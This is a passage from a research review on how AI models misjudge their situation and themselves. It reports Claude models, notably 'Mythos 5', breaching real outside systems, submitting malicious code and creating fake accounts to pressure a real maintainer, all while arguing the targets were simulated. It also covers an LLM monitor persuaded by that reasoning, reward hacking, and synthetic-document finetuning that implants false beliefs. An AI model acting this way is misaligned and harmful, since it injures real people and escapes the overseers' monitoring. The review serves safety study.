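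Unlike Mythos 5, this model admitted its bias readily. When a questioner said it had treated signs of simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, the model conceded at least part of this in every answer and all of it in 60%. But it concluded that the environment was real in only 28% of answers, so in most of them it recognised the faulty reasoning and still kept its conclusion.

A hypothetical question had a similar result. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It continued anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by choosing a narrower action.

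In the original run, the model broke into an outside company's system, then recognised a real company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, which made the original outcome look more like luck. It always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

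If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would be about as likely as not to stop within 120 actions and almost certain to stop within a thousand, so its blind spot would be temporary. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might be trapped and never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

### The pressure to finish

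The research model behaved differently when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason. When they replayed the run from the point where the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they replayed it from the model's later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Without the option to stop, the model correctly interpreted unambiguous evidence that systems were real and never attacked them, but it then always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

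An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but the abort failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it entered an outsider's system, which it described as part of the exercise, though it never called its environment simulated.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave yet another justification after it came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. In follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation to act. When asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real only reduced how often it acted against the site from 69% to 67%, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were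 harmless reading.

The three models held different premises, but each premise allowed the model to continue its task. Correcting one premise might lead a model to adopt another. This favours remedies that address the drive to finish, such as permission to stop. Anthropic now also asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the model changes its mind about where it is and, unlike a false claim, doesn't give it a premise to defend.

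### The British investigation

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In these tests, the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It called the people it was targeting "personas".

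Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack with simulated responses. They took the summary the model would have received after a compaction, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Once the summary had about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

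In Anthropic's experiments, one plain sentence was enough to block the original route. The results may differ because Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of past work. The fading effect of the scope reminder would fit that explanation, but the two investigations also used different tasks and edits.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from their replies. Mythos 5 used 14 of them. In 90% of replies, it cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. Other arguments were circular. In 34% of replies, the model reasoned that an exercise needs a reliable way in, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This assumes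 that attacking the maintainer was the intended way in. In a few replies, it offered its own posts on the project's page as evidence.

Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks, but they had no access to the details of the model's training.

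Other models showed the same gap between words and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

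METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four earlier incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### The monitor that the model persuaded

Developers often use one language model to monitor another's actions and chain of thought. Anthropic later ran such a monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the prompts, actions and outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%.

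Biased reasoning is harder to catch than plain deception in one respect, because the transcript contains a consistent argument instead of a confession, and a second reader may accept that argument for the same reasons as the first. But hiding the argument from the monitor isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote that it had reached a real company. When the monitor saw that run's actions and outputs without the reasoning, it flagged none of them.

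A monitor with a narrower task did better on Mythos 5. The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks each proposed action before it happens, and would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

### Training and later models

Anthropic searched for the origin of the bias and did not find a single cause. Mildly biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of the reinforcement learning episodes Anthropic examined. It did not become more common as training went on, so training does not seem to have directly rewarded it.

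In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website it was using was simulated. The website was in fact simulated, as are many of Anthropic's training tasks, and the company suspects that its models now tend to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Training on such tasks may not correct that tendency, because a model that checks its surroundings and one that always assumes a simulation can earn the same score, just as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald seen so far.

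Training can still penalise what a model does with the premise. Anthropic has built tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but didn't use them to train the released model, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning, using more such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

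Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, average below 2 on the same scale. Several older models average higher than Mythos 5, so scores on this scale don't explain why its behaviour was so much worse. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a different set of 100 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

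The newer models may be better at reading evidence, or better at noticing when someone is testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs in the British scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

The harmful runs in Anthropic's simulated exercise are also hard to interpret. In every one, the model had correctly said that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. A safe test of whether a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation has to take place in a simulation, where that belief is true. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. Models sometimes say this during ordinary work too. OpenAI has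 reported signs of it in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

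## Language models trained to hold false beliefs

Investigators had to infer what Mythos 5 believed from the text it produced, and they never settled the question. Researchers in a laboratory can instead choose a falsehood, train a model to believe it, and test whether the model can find the error by thinking. They know what the error is and how it got there, although they still have to show that the model believes it.

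The usual method is *synthetic document finetuning*, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested on 24 falsehoods. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world where the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
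2. A language model invents documents that would exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises them.
3. Researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The documents for one falsehood cost about $80 to generate. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and implanted one falsehood at a time.

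Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others. For *prompting*, they put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. *Mechanistic editing* finds the weights that seem to store a fact and changes them directly.

### Measuring the depth of a belief

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call *belief depth* by checking whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it, whether the model maintained it under scrutiny and challenge, and whether the model's internal activations represented it the way they represent things the model knows.

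For the first measure, Slocum and colleagues asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. They asked the cake model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Finetuned and prompted models both used their false claims in such estimates and in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often changing one detail without producing a coherent belief.

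For the third measure, they trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe classified most of them as true, but it did the same for claims a model had only read in its prompt. They also trained a stricter probe on examples that included other implanted claims, both true and false, and tested it on a claim it had not seen. The table shows how the finetuning results depended on the kind of falsehood.

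| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under scrutiny | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad failed | Held | Missed all of them |
| Event shortly before that date | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected them |
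| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

The result in the first row is the least impressive, because the original model already tended to agree with the false versions of these events. More generally, the probability the original model assigned to a falsehood predicted how well training would instill it, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests.

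The stricter probe shows that many implanted claims leave a trace, but the trace may partly reflect the wording of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief. Those documents use words like "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do. The researchers also needed to know which training examples were false before they could build the probe. An investigator looking for an unknown error in a real model would first have to find such examples.

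### Telling the model that it is wrong

In one test of self-scrutiny, researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to use common sense and first principles to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This lowered the finetuned models' agreement with their false claims only slightly, but prompted models often went back to the true answer. For example, Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment. Given this instruction, the prompted model said so, while the finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

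In another test, the model had to find what was false in a passage supporting its claim. The Kansas model tried to correct a detail about a six-week abortion ban but restated it, and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

The researchers also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns. The finetuned models usually kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade their opponent. But in the published debate about Kansas, the opponent mainly argues that such a narrow win could not have had immediate legal effects. This argument is weak because a narrow win has the same legal effect as a large one, so the model's resistance here isn't strong evidence that it would resist a better argument.

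The egregious falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Such a model still has the knowledge to correct itself, but whether it uses that knowledge depends on how it is questioned.

Slocum and colleagues found that making Qwen3-32B reason for longer, or asking it to reason more rigorously, did not consistently reduce its belief in six falsehoods they had implanted. The model is trained to reason before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced its reasoning to an exact length. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.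 The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and for the more plausible falsehoods it usually switched to the false claim.

These tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. Current models can reason usefully for much longer, so the tests don't show how they would handle an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training had not rewarded models for questioning their firm beliefs, and that future training might. But longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The Claude research model spent about 50,000 tokens on whether its internet was real and came to the wrong conclusion.

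A model told that it had recently learned something false seldom identified the claim, but it often mentioned the claim when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. That question may work only because the training documents repeatedly described the claim as surprising. An error learned in ordinary training might not be described that way.

### Which evidence changes the answer

Pointing out a conflict between the implanted claim and some other fact usually failed to change the models' belief. The models argued that both could be true, often with vague appeals to nuance. But when the researchers simulated a web search that returned a full account of the truth, belief in the falsehood fell substantially.

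The models may not have recognised the better evidence. When the search returned the false account, the original model moved towards the falsehood to a similar degree, even though it had started with the true belief. The models seem to follow whatever authoritative text they have just read, so a finetuned model would presumably return to its false belief in the next conversation.

By this report's definition, most of these beliefs are blind spots but not clear cases of being trapped. The models could not correct them through reflection alone, but could revise them when given evidence. A false belief about oven temperature, for example, gives a model no reason to distrust a cooking website that contradicts it. The belief persists because thousands of documents put it in the weights and the model seldom checks it.

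One result suggests that a belief can affect how a model judges evidence. After finetuning, models rated the synthetic documents about the falsehood they had been taught as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the recent events, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. If a model then trusted similar documents more readily, that trust would help preserve the false belief. But the training may only have made the documents' style familiar, and the experiment didn't test whether the higher ratings made the belief harder to remove.

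The researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise the notice when asked about it, but they still came to believe all but the egregious falsehoods. By contrast, a model did not form the belief when it was trained on conversations in which its instructions told it to pretend that the claim was true.

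### Belief or pretence

It is hard to test whether a model believes something or is only pretending to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether synthetic documents have implanted a belief is essentially the same problem as checking any other belief of a model. Knowing which documents a model was trained on doesn't establish whether it believes them.

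In an independent replication of an earlier version of the tests, an ordinary model told to pretend that a false claim about honey was true scored 100% on all four of the original measures of belief. It scored almost as high when further instructions encouraged scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues' pretending model also did well on direct questions, but it did badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. Either way, a high score on direct questions is poor evidence of belief.

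Slocum and colleagues therefore tried situations where a false answer would cause real harm, which gives a model trained to be harmless a reason to stop pretending. When the falsehood was a subtle error or concerned an event before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave it up much more often than the finetuned model did. This is some of the best evidence that finetuning does more than teach a model to pretend.

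Another independent experiment used probes to test whether implanting a belief also affects related claims. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), training on the cake falsehood also raised the probe's scores for claims that would follow from it. In a model with 8 billion, the score for the falsehood rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for the related claims hardly changed. The larger model had apparently stored the claim more narrowly. The models and the sets of statements were small, so this difference may not extend to models the size of Llama 70B, where Slocum and colleagues saw beliefs influence estimates only distantly related to them.

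The subject may matter as well. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions carried over to a practical task more readily.

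### A belief that later training ignored

If a belief is deep, it should also affect what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that exits before its tests have run. Models that learn to do this often behave badly in unrelated situations, perhaps because their original training linked cheating with bad character. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent this wider misbehavior.

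Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect with a belief. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates, and approved of its own cheating. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to score well.

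The model given the belief learned to cheat and also became worse in other ways, more so than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score for misaligned behaviour, where higher is worse, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The instruction did not have this effect. Models that received it during training learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that never did.

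Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right. Once the model learned to cheat, its ethical answers became markedly more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. They think synthetic documents can add a new association but can't easily override an old one.

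They tested one model and one set of tasks, with far less text than original training uses, so a larger or better collection of documents might succeed. The documents may also have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct by mentioning cheating so often. But the result suggests that training a model on documents that contradict its error could fail to repair it. The model could pass every test of belief and still learn as if the error were true.

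### From facts to foundations

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts. The closest they came to testing a foundational belief was the claim that mathematics differs from place to place, so that 2 + 2 has different answers in different cities and π varies between 3.14 and 3.17. A model that really reasoned this way would have trouble checking anything by calculation. But a model can say that arithmetic varies and still add normally, just as the gravity model could both use its false law and criticise it.

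The independent experiment on neighbouring beliefs included the same claim. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the average gap between a probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.67. Much of this fall may come from the change of subject matter rather than from damage to the model's general grasp of truth, because training on ordinary mathematical reasoning also reduced the gap, to 0.75.

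Other experiments have changed more fundamental beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's supposed tendency to cheat. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but they could make it more or less common, which suggests that a model's beliefs about itself can guide its behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents about the principles a model is supposed to follow. Two models could then learn different values from identical later training, depending on which principles they had read about.

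Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closest to changing a standard of evidence. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements linking aliases to people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. They marked statements that agreed with the answers with one random string of letters, and statements that contradicted them with another. In a second round of training, they used only new statements, and the model learned more from those marked with the reliable string. It had learned which source to rely on, and this changed what it learned afterwards.

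In a variant where the trusted string was usually but not always right, the model absorbed the trusted string's false statements more than the other string's true ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false statements. But the effects were fairly small, and on one test the model learned even better from a string it had never seen before, which the researchers couldn't explain.

None of these experiments tested whether a changed standard would keep a model from recognizing, on reflection, that the standard was bad. Researchers could test this by training a model to apply a bad rule in many subjects, such as treating a source's past failures as a reason to trust it. After checking that the model also used the rule in subjects missing from its training, they would show it the rule's record of failure, ask whether it should keep the rule, and vary how much evidence and time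 it had. They would compare it with a second model trained to believe an ordinary falsehood equally firmly. If more evidence helped the second model correct its belief but made the first more confident in its rule, the researchers would have built something close to a counter-inductor. They could then test whether finetuning removed the rule or only changed what the model said about it.

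## Language models examining their own answers and abilities

Researchers planted the falsehoods in those experiments, but language models also make their own mistakes, such as getting a sum wrong or misjudging what they can do. A model working alone can find these mistakes only by examining its work or itself. It may miss one because it lacks the information it needs, because it has the information but doesn't check, or because its training taught it to confirm its first answer. Each cause needs a different fix, and greater capability would not remove all of them.

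In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models could not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless somebody told them which answers were wrong. Those models answered almost immediately. Most leading models today are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a long chain of thought before answering, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to them.

### The same mistake in two places

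*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes a model that can't recognize an error from one that doesn't check for it. The test puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the test begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3". The only difference is the hidden formatting that marks who wrote which words. In Tsui's example, the model politely corrects the user and explains addition, but when the error is in its own reply, it ends the reply there without correcting it.

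Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from a user)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the average was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions, and the figure was almost the same for puzzles in logic and object tracking. Ignorance can't explain the gap, because the models corrected the same errors when a user made them.

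When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, alongside the results for reasoning versions of the same models.

| Model | Left alone | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
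| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The Qwen3 models can run with long reasoning on or off, so each of those rows describes a single set of weights. With long reasoning off, Qwen3-32B almost never recovered from an error that it could usually correct with long reasoning on.

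Tsui blames the training examples. People who write example answers leave out their false starts. In several popular collections of such answers, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however". In two collections that reasoning models wrote, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Tsui finetuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and its blind spot fell by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had apparently learned a general habit.

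The activations of two small models suggest how the habit works. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations when the error was its own and when it was the user's. Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error made the model correct itself more often. At a strong setting, the Llama model sometimes wrote the label that opens a new reply before making its correction, as if its earlier words had become a user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way. The labels may partly explain why fresh instances of Mythos 5 judged its evidence better than the original run did.

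These errors were planted, however, and a model that would never write "1 + 1 = 3" can easily recognise it as wrong. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as somebody else's work. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, whoever had made them. A failure to look therefore explains at least 4 to 11% of the missed natural mistakes, but the full share is unknown.

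### Checking that ends where it began

Reasoning models review their work, often at length. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another language model mark every point where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

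Over 90% of the reflections left the model's answer unchanged. For most of the models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is less worrying than it seems, because a model that gets nine problems out of ten right at the first attempt should confirm its answer at least nine times out of ten. The small gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answers are right 75% of the time and its final answers 78%, reflection has corrected, on balance, about one wrong answer in eight. The models also checked themselves more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where there were more mistakes to find.

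Kang and colleagues then tested what a model learns from training on reflections. They finetuned two small models on solutions cut off after between one and six possible answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on solutions with six answers gave a final accuracy about 4 points higher than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better correction for only 0.3.

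The choice of training examples could explain this result without contradicting Tsui's finding that training can teach self-correction. Kang and colleagues kept only solutions in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, so their models mostly saw examples of confirming correct answers. Tsui's examples included mistakes that the writer caught. In both experiments, the models seem to have learned the kind of checking they were shown.

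Other evidence suggests that models correct themselves well. Tsui found that reasoning models recover from planted errors about equally often in their own text and in a user's. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that a range of open models, including some not specially trained in long reasoning, corrected errors that experimenters had inserted into their chains of thought. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings. The model didn't produce the inserted error, so it may detect that the error doesn't fit. A model's own first answer has already passed whatever checks the model made while producing it, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones it judges correct.

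More rounds of checking don't obviously help with those errors. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, had three small models from 2024 revise the same answer ten times. By the later rounds they were changing less than half as much text as at the start, and their accuracy in arithmetic and programming stayed level or fell slightly. One outside check in the third round made them change more text again, though this didn't necessarily improve their answers. These models are old and weak, but the much stronger Claude research model also made its mistake about the internet despite long deliberation.

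So the 2023 conclusion is out of date for slips that a model has the knowledge to recognise, but it still fairly describes cases where the review relies on the same mistaken reasoning as the answer.

### A concept placed in the activations

A model may rely on a mistaken premise that never appears in its text. To find such a premise by introspection, the model would need some access to its own activations. Asking the model cannot establish whether it has this access, because it has learned from human writing about inner life and could imitate that writing without examining anything.

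In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test in which the experimenter knows the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to "targeted digital neurosurgery". For the main experiment, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used 50 words and the following steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
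2. Subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and on some trials add the pattern to its activations.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. If the model mentioned the concept first, the injection might simply have made it write "dust", and it could then have inferred the injection from reading its own words.

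Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at a suitable strength about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

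Lindsey checked two ordinary explanations for the successes. One was that an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. But injections didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. The other was that the injection made the model likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect it was a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it noticed nothing, it could talk about any concept. The model still succeeded in 18% of trials.

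The model did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey injected a concept and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed. This condition is more realistic for a model with a faulty foundation, since nobody will have told it that something might be wrong or where to look.

In another experiment, closer to Tsui's, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. The model apparently checked the word against some trace of what it had been about to write, which an experimenter could alter. So models can sometimes tell that words in their own reply aren't theirs, though most of Tsui's models continued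 without correcting an error planted in the same position.

### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out an ambiguity in Lindsey's design. The model's state is unusual on all the trials, and only the trials, where somebody has changed its activations, so a model that detects only an unusual state would score just as well as one that recognises the change.

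To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some successes and very few false alarms, also reported injected thoughts on these trials. When the researchers let the models answer that the prompt was the cause, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude only that this test doesn't show that the models can introspect, which leaves open the possibility that they can.

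Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the model did. The model's accuracy, which had looked like evidence that it could read its own inner states, therefore did not require that ability. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer revealed them, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

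Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, make the related argument that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify it. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, offers some evidence against this. When a concept was inserted into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's answers carried some information about which of nine concepts it was. With a helpful prompt, they carried 1.05 bits, while perfect identification would require about 3.2.

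Kulveit's more striking result is that the Qwen model detected injections it did not report. It normally denied that anything had been injected, but the activations in its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers before the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, the share of injections that the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

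Even a vague sense that something is off could be useful, because it might prompt a model to stop and check even if it can't identify the problem. But a model notices an injected concept because the concept is out of place, and a mistaken prior isn't. The prior has been part of the network since training and shapes what is normal for the network. A model could therefore pass Lindsey's test every time and have no hint that one of its priors was wrong.

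### What training does to self-reports

Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* quotes Lindsey as saying that the ability "emerged without training". Nobody trained the models to detect injections, but other kinds of training do seem to matter. Lindsey found that models trained only to predict text did no better than chance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found the same in open models, which detected injections best when playing their usual role of assistant. Macar traces the ability to a later stage of training, in which a model learns by comparing better and worse answers.

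Training can also make a model less willing to report on itself. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's exercises. Versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better, although some of these also claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied eight small open models and found that they wrote more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" with the usual chat formatting, and more phrases like "I feel" without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so neither way of speaking is good evidence about what goes on inside the model.

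After a year of such experiments, Shiller (2026, *LLM Introspection*) repeated many of them on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller finds that other factors, including trained denials of having a mind, can account for much of the apparent introspection, though not conclusively. The most promising candidates for introspection are models whose activations only their developers can examine, and Shiller thinks those developers now have to show that their models are different.

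Other research tests how well models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that a model finetuned to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model with the same information about the first. Its predictions were poor for long outputs, such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models can access information about their own behaviour that an outsider couldn't infer, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

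A model can predict its own answer without being able to find a fault in it. The easiest way to predict the answer is to start working it out and report the result, and Singh and colleagues note that the finding from 2024 is consistent with models doing this. A model that did so would correctly predict every wrong answer it gave, but would also judge each one to be right.

Developers can also read a model's activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for this, which Anthropic later used on Mythos 5. When the researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A model's text can therefore leave out something its network represents, though these cases don't show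 whether the model could have reported it if asked.

### Models' beliefs about themselves

A model's picture of itself affects which tasks it attempts and how much it relies on its own results. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they were, after removing the hidden instructions that supply the answer in an ordinary chat. The models correctly identified their family, but not their size or version.

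A version number is a name that a company gives a model, so someone has to tell the model what it is. The model couldn't find it by looking at its activations, just as a baby can't discover its own name by thinking, so not knowing it isn't a failure of introspection.

Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of overall ability, and recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, one of the company's small, cheap models. Variengien then gave models web access and let them write and run code so that they could test their abilities. They barely changed their estimates, and most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and assuming that they must be a model released after that.

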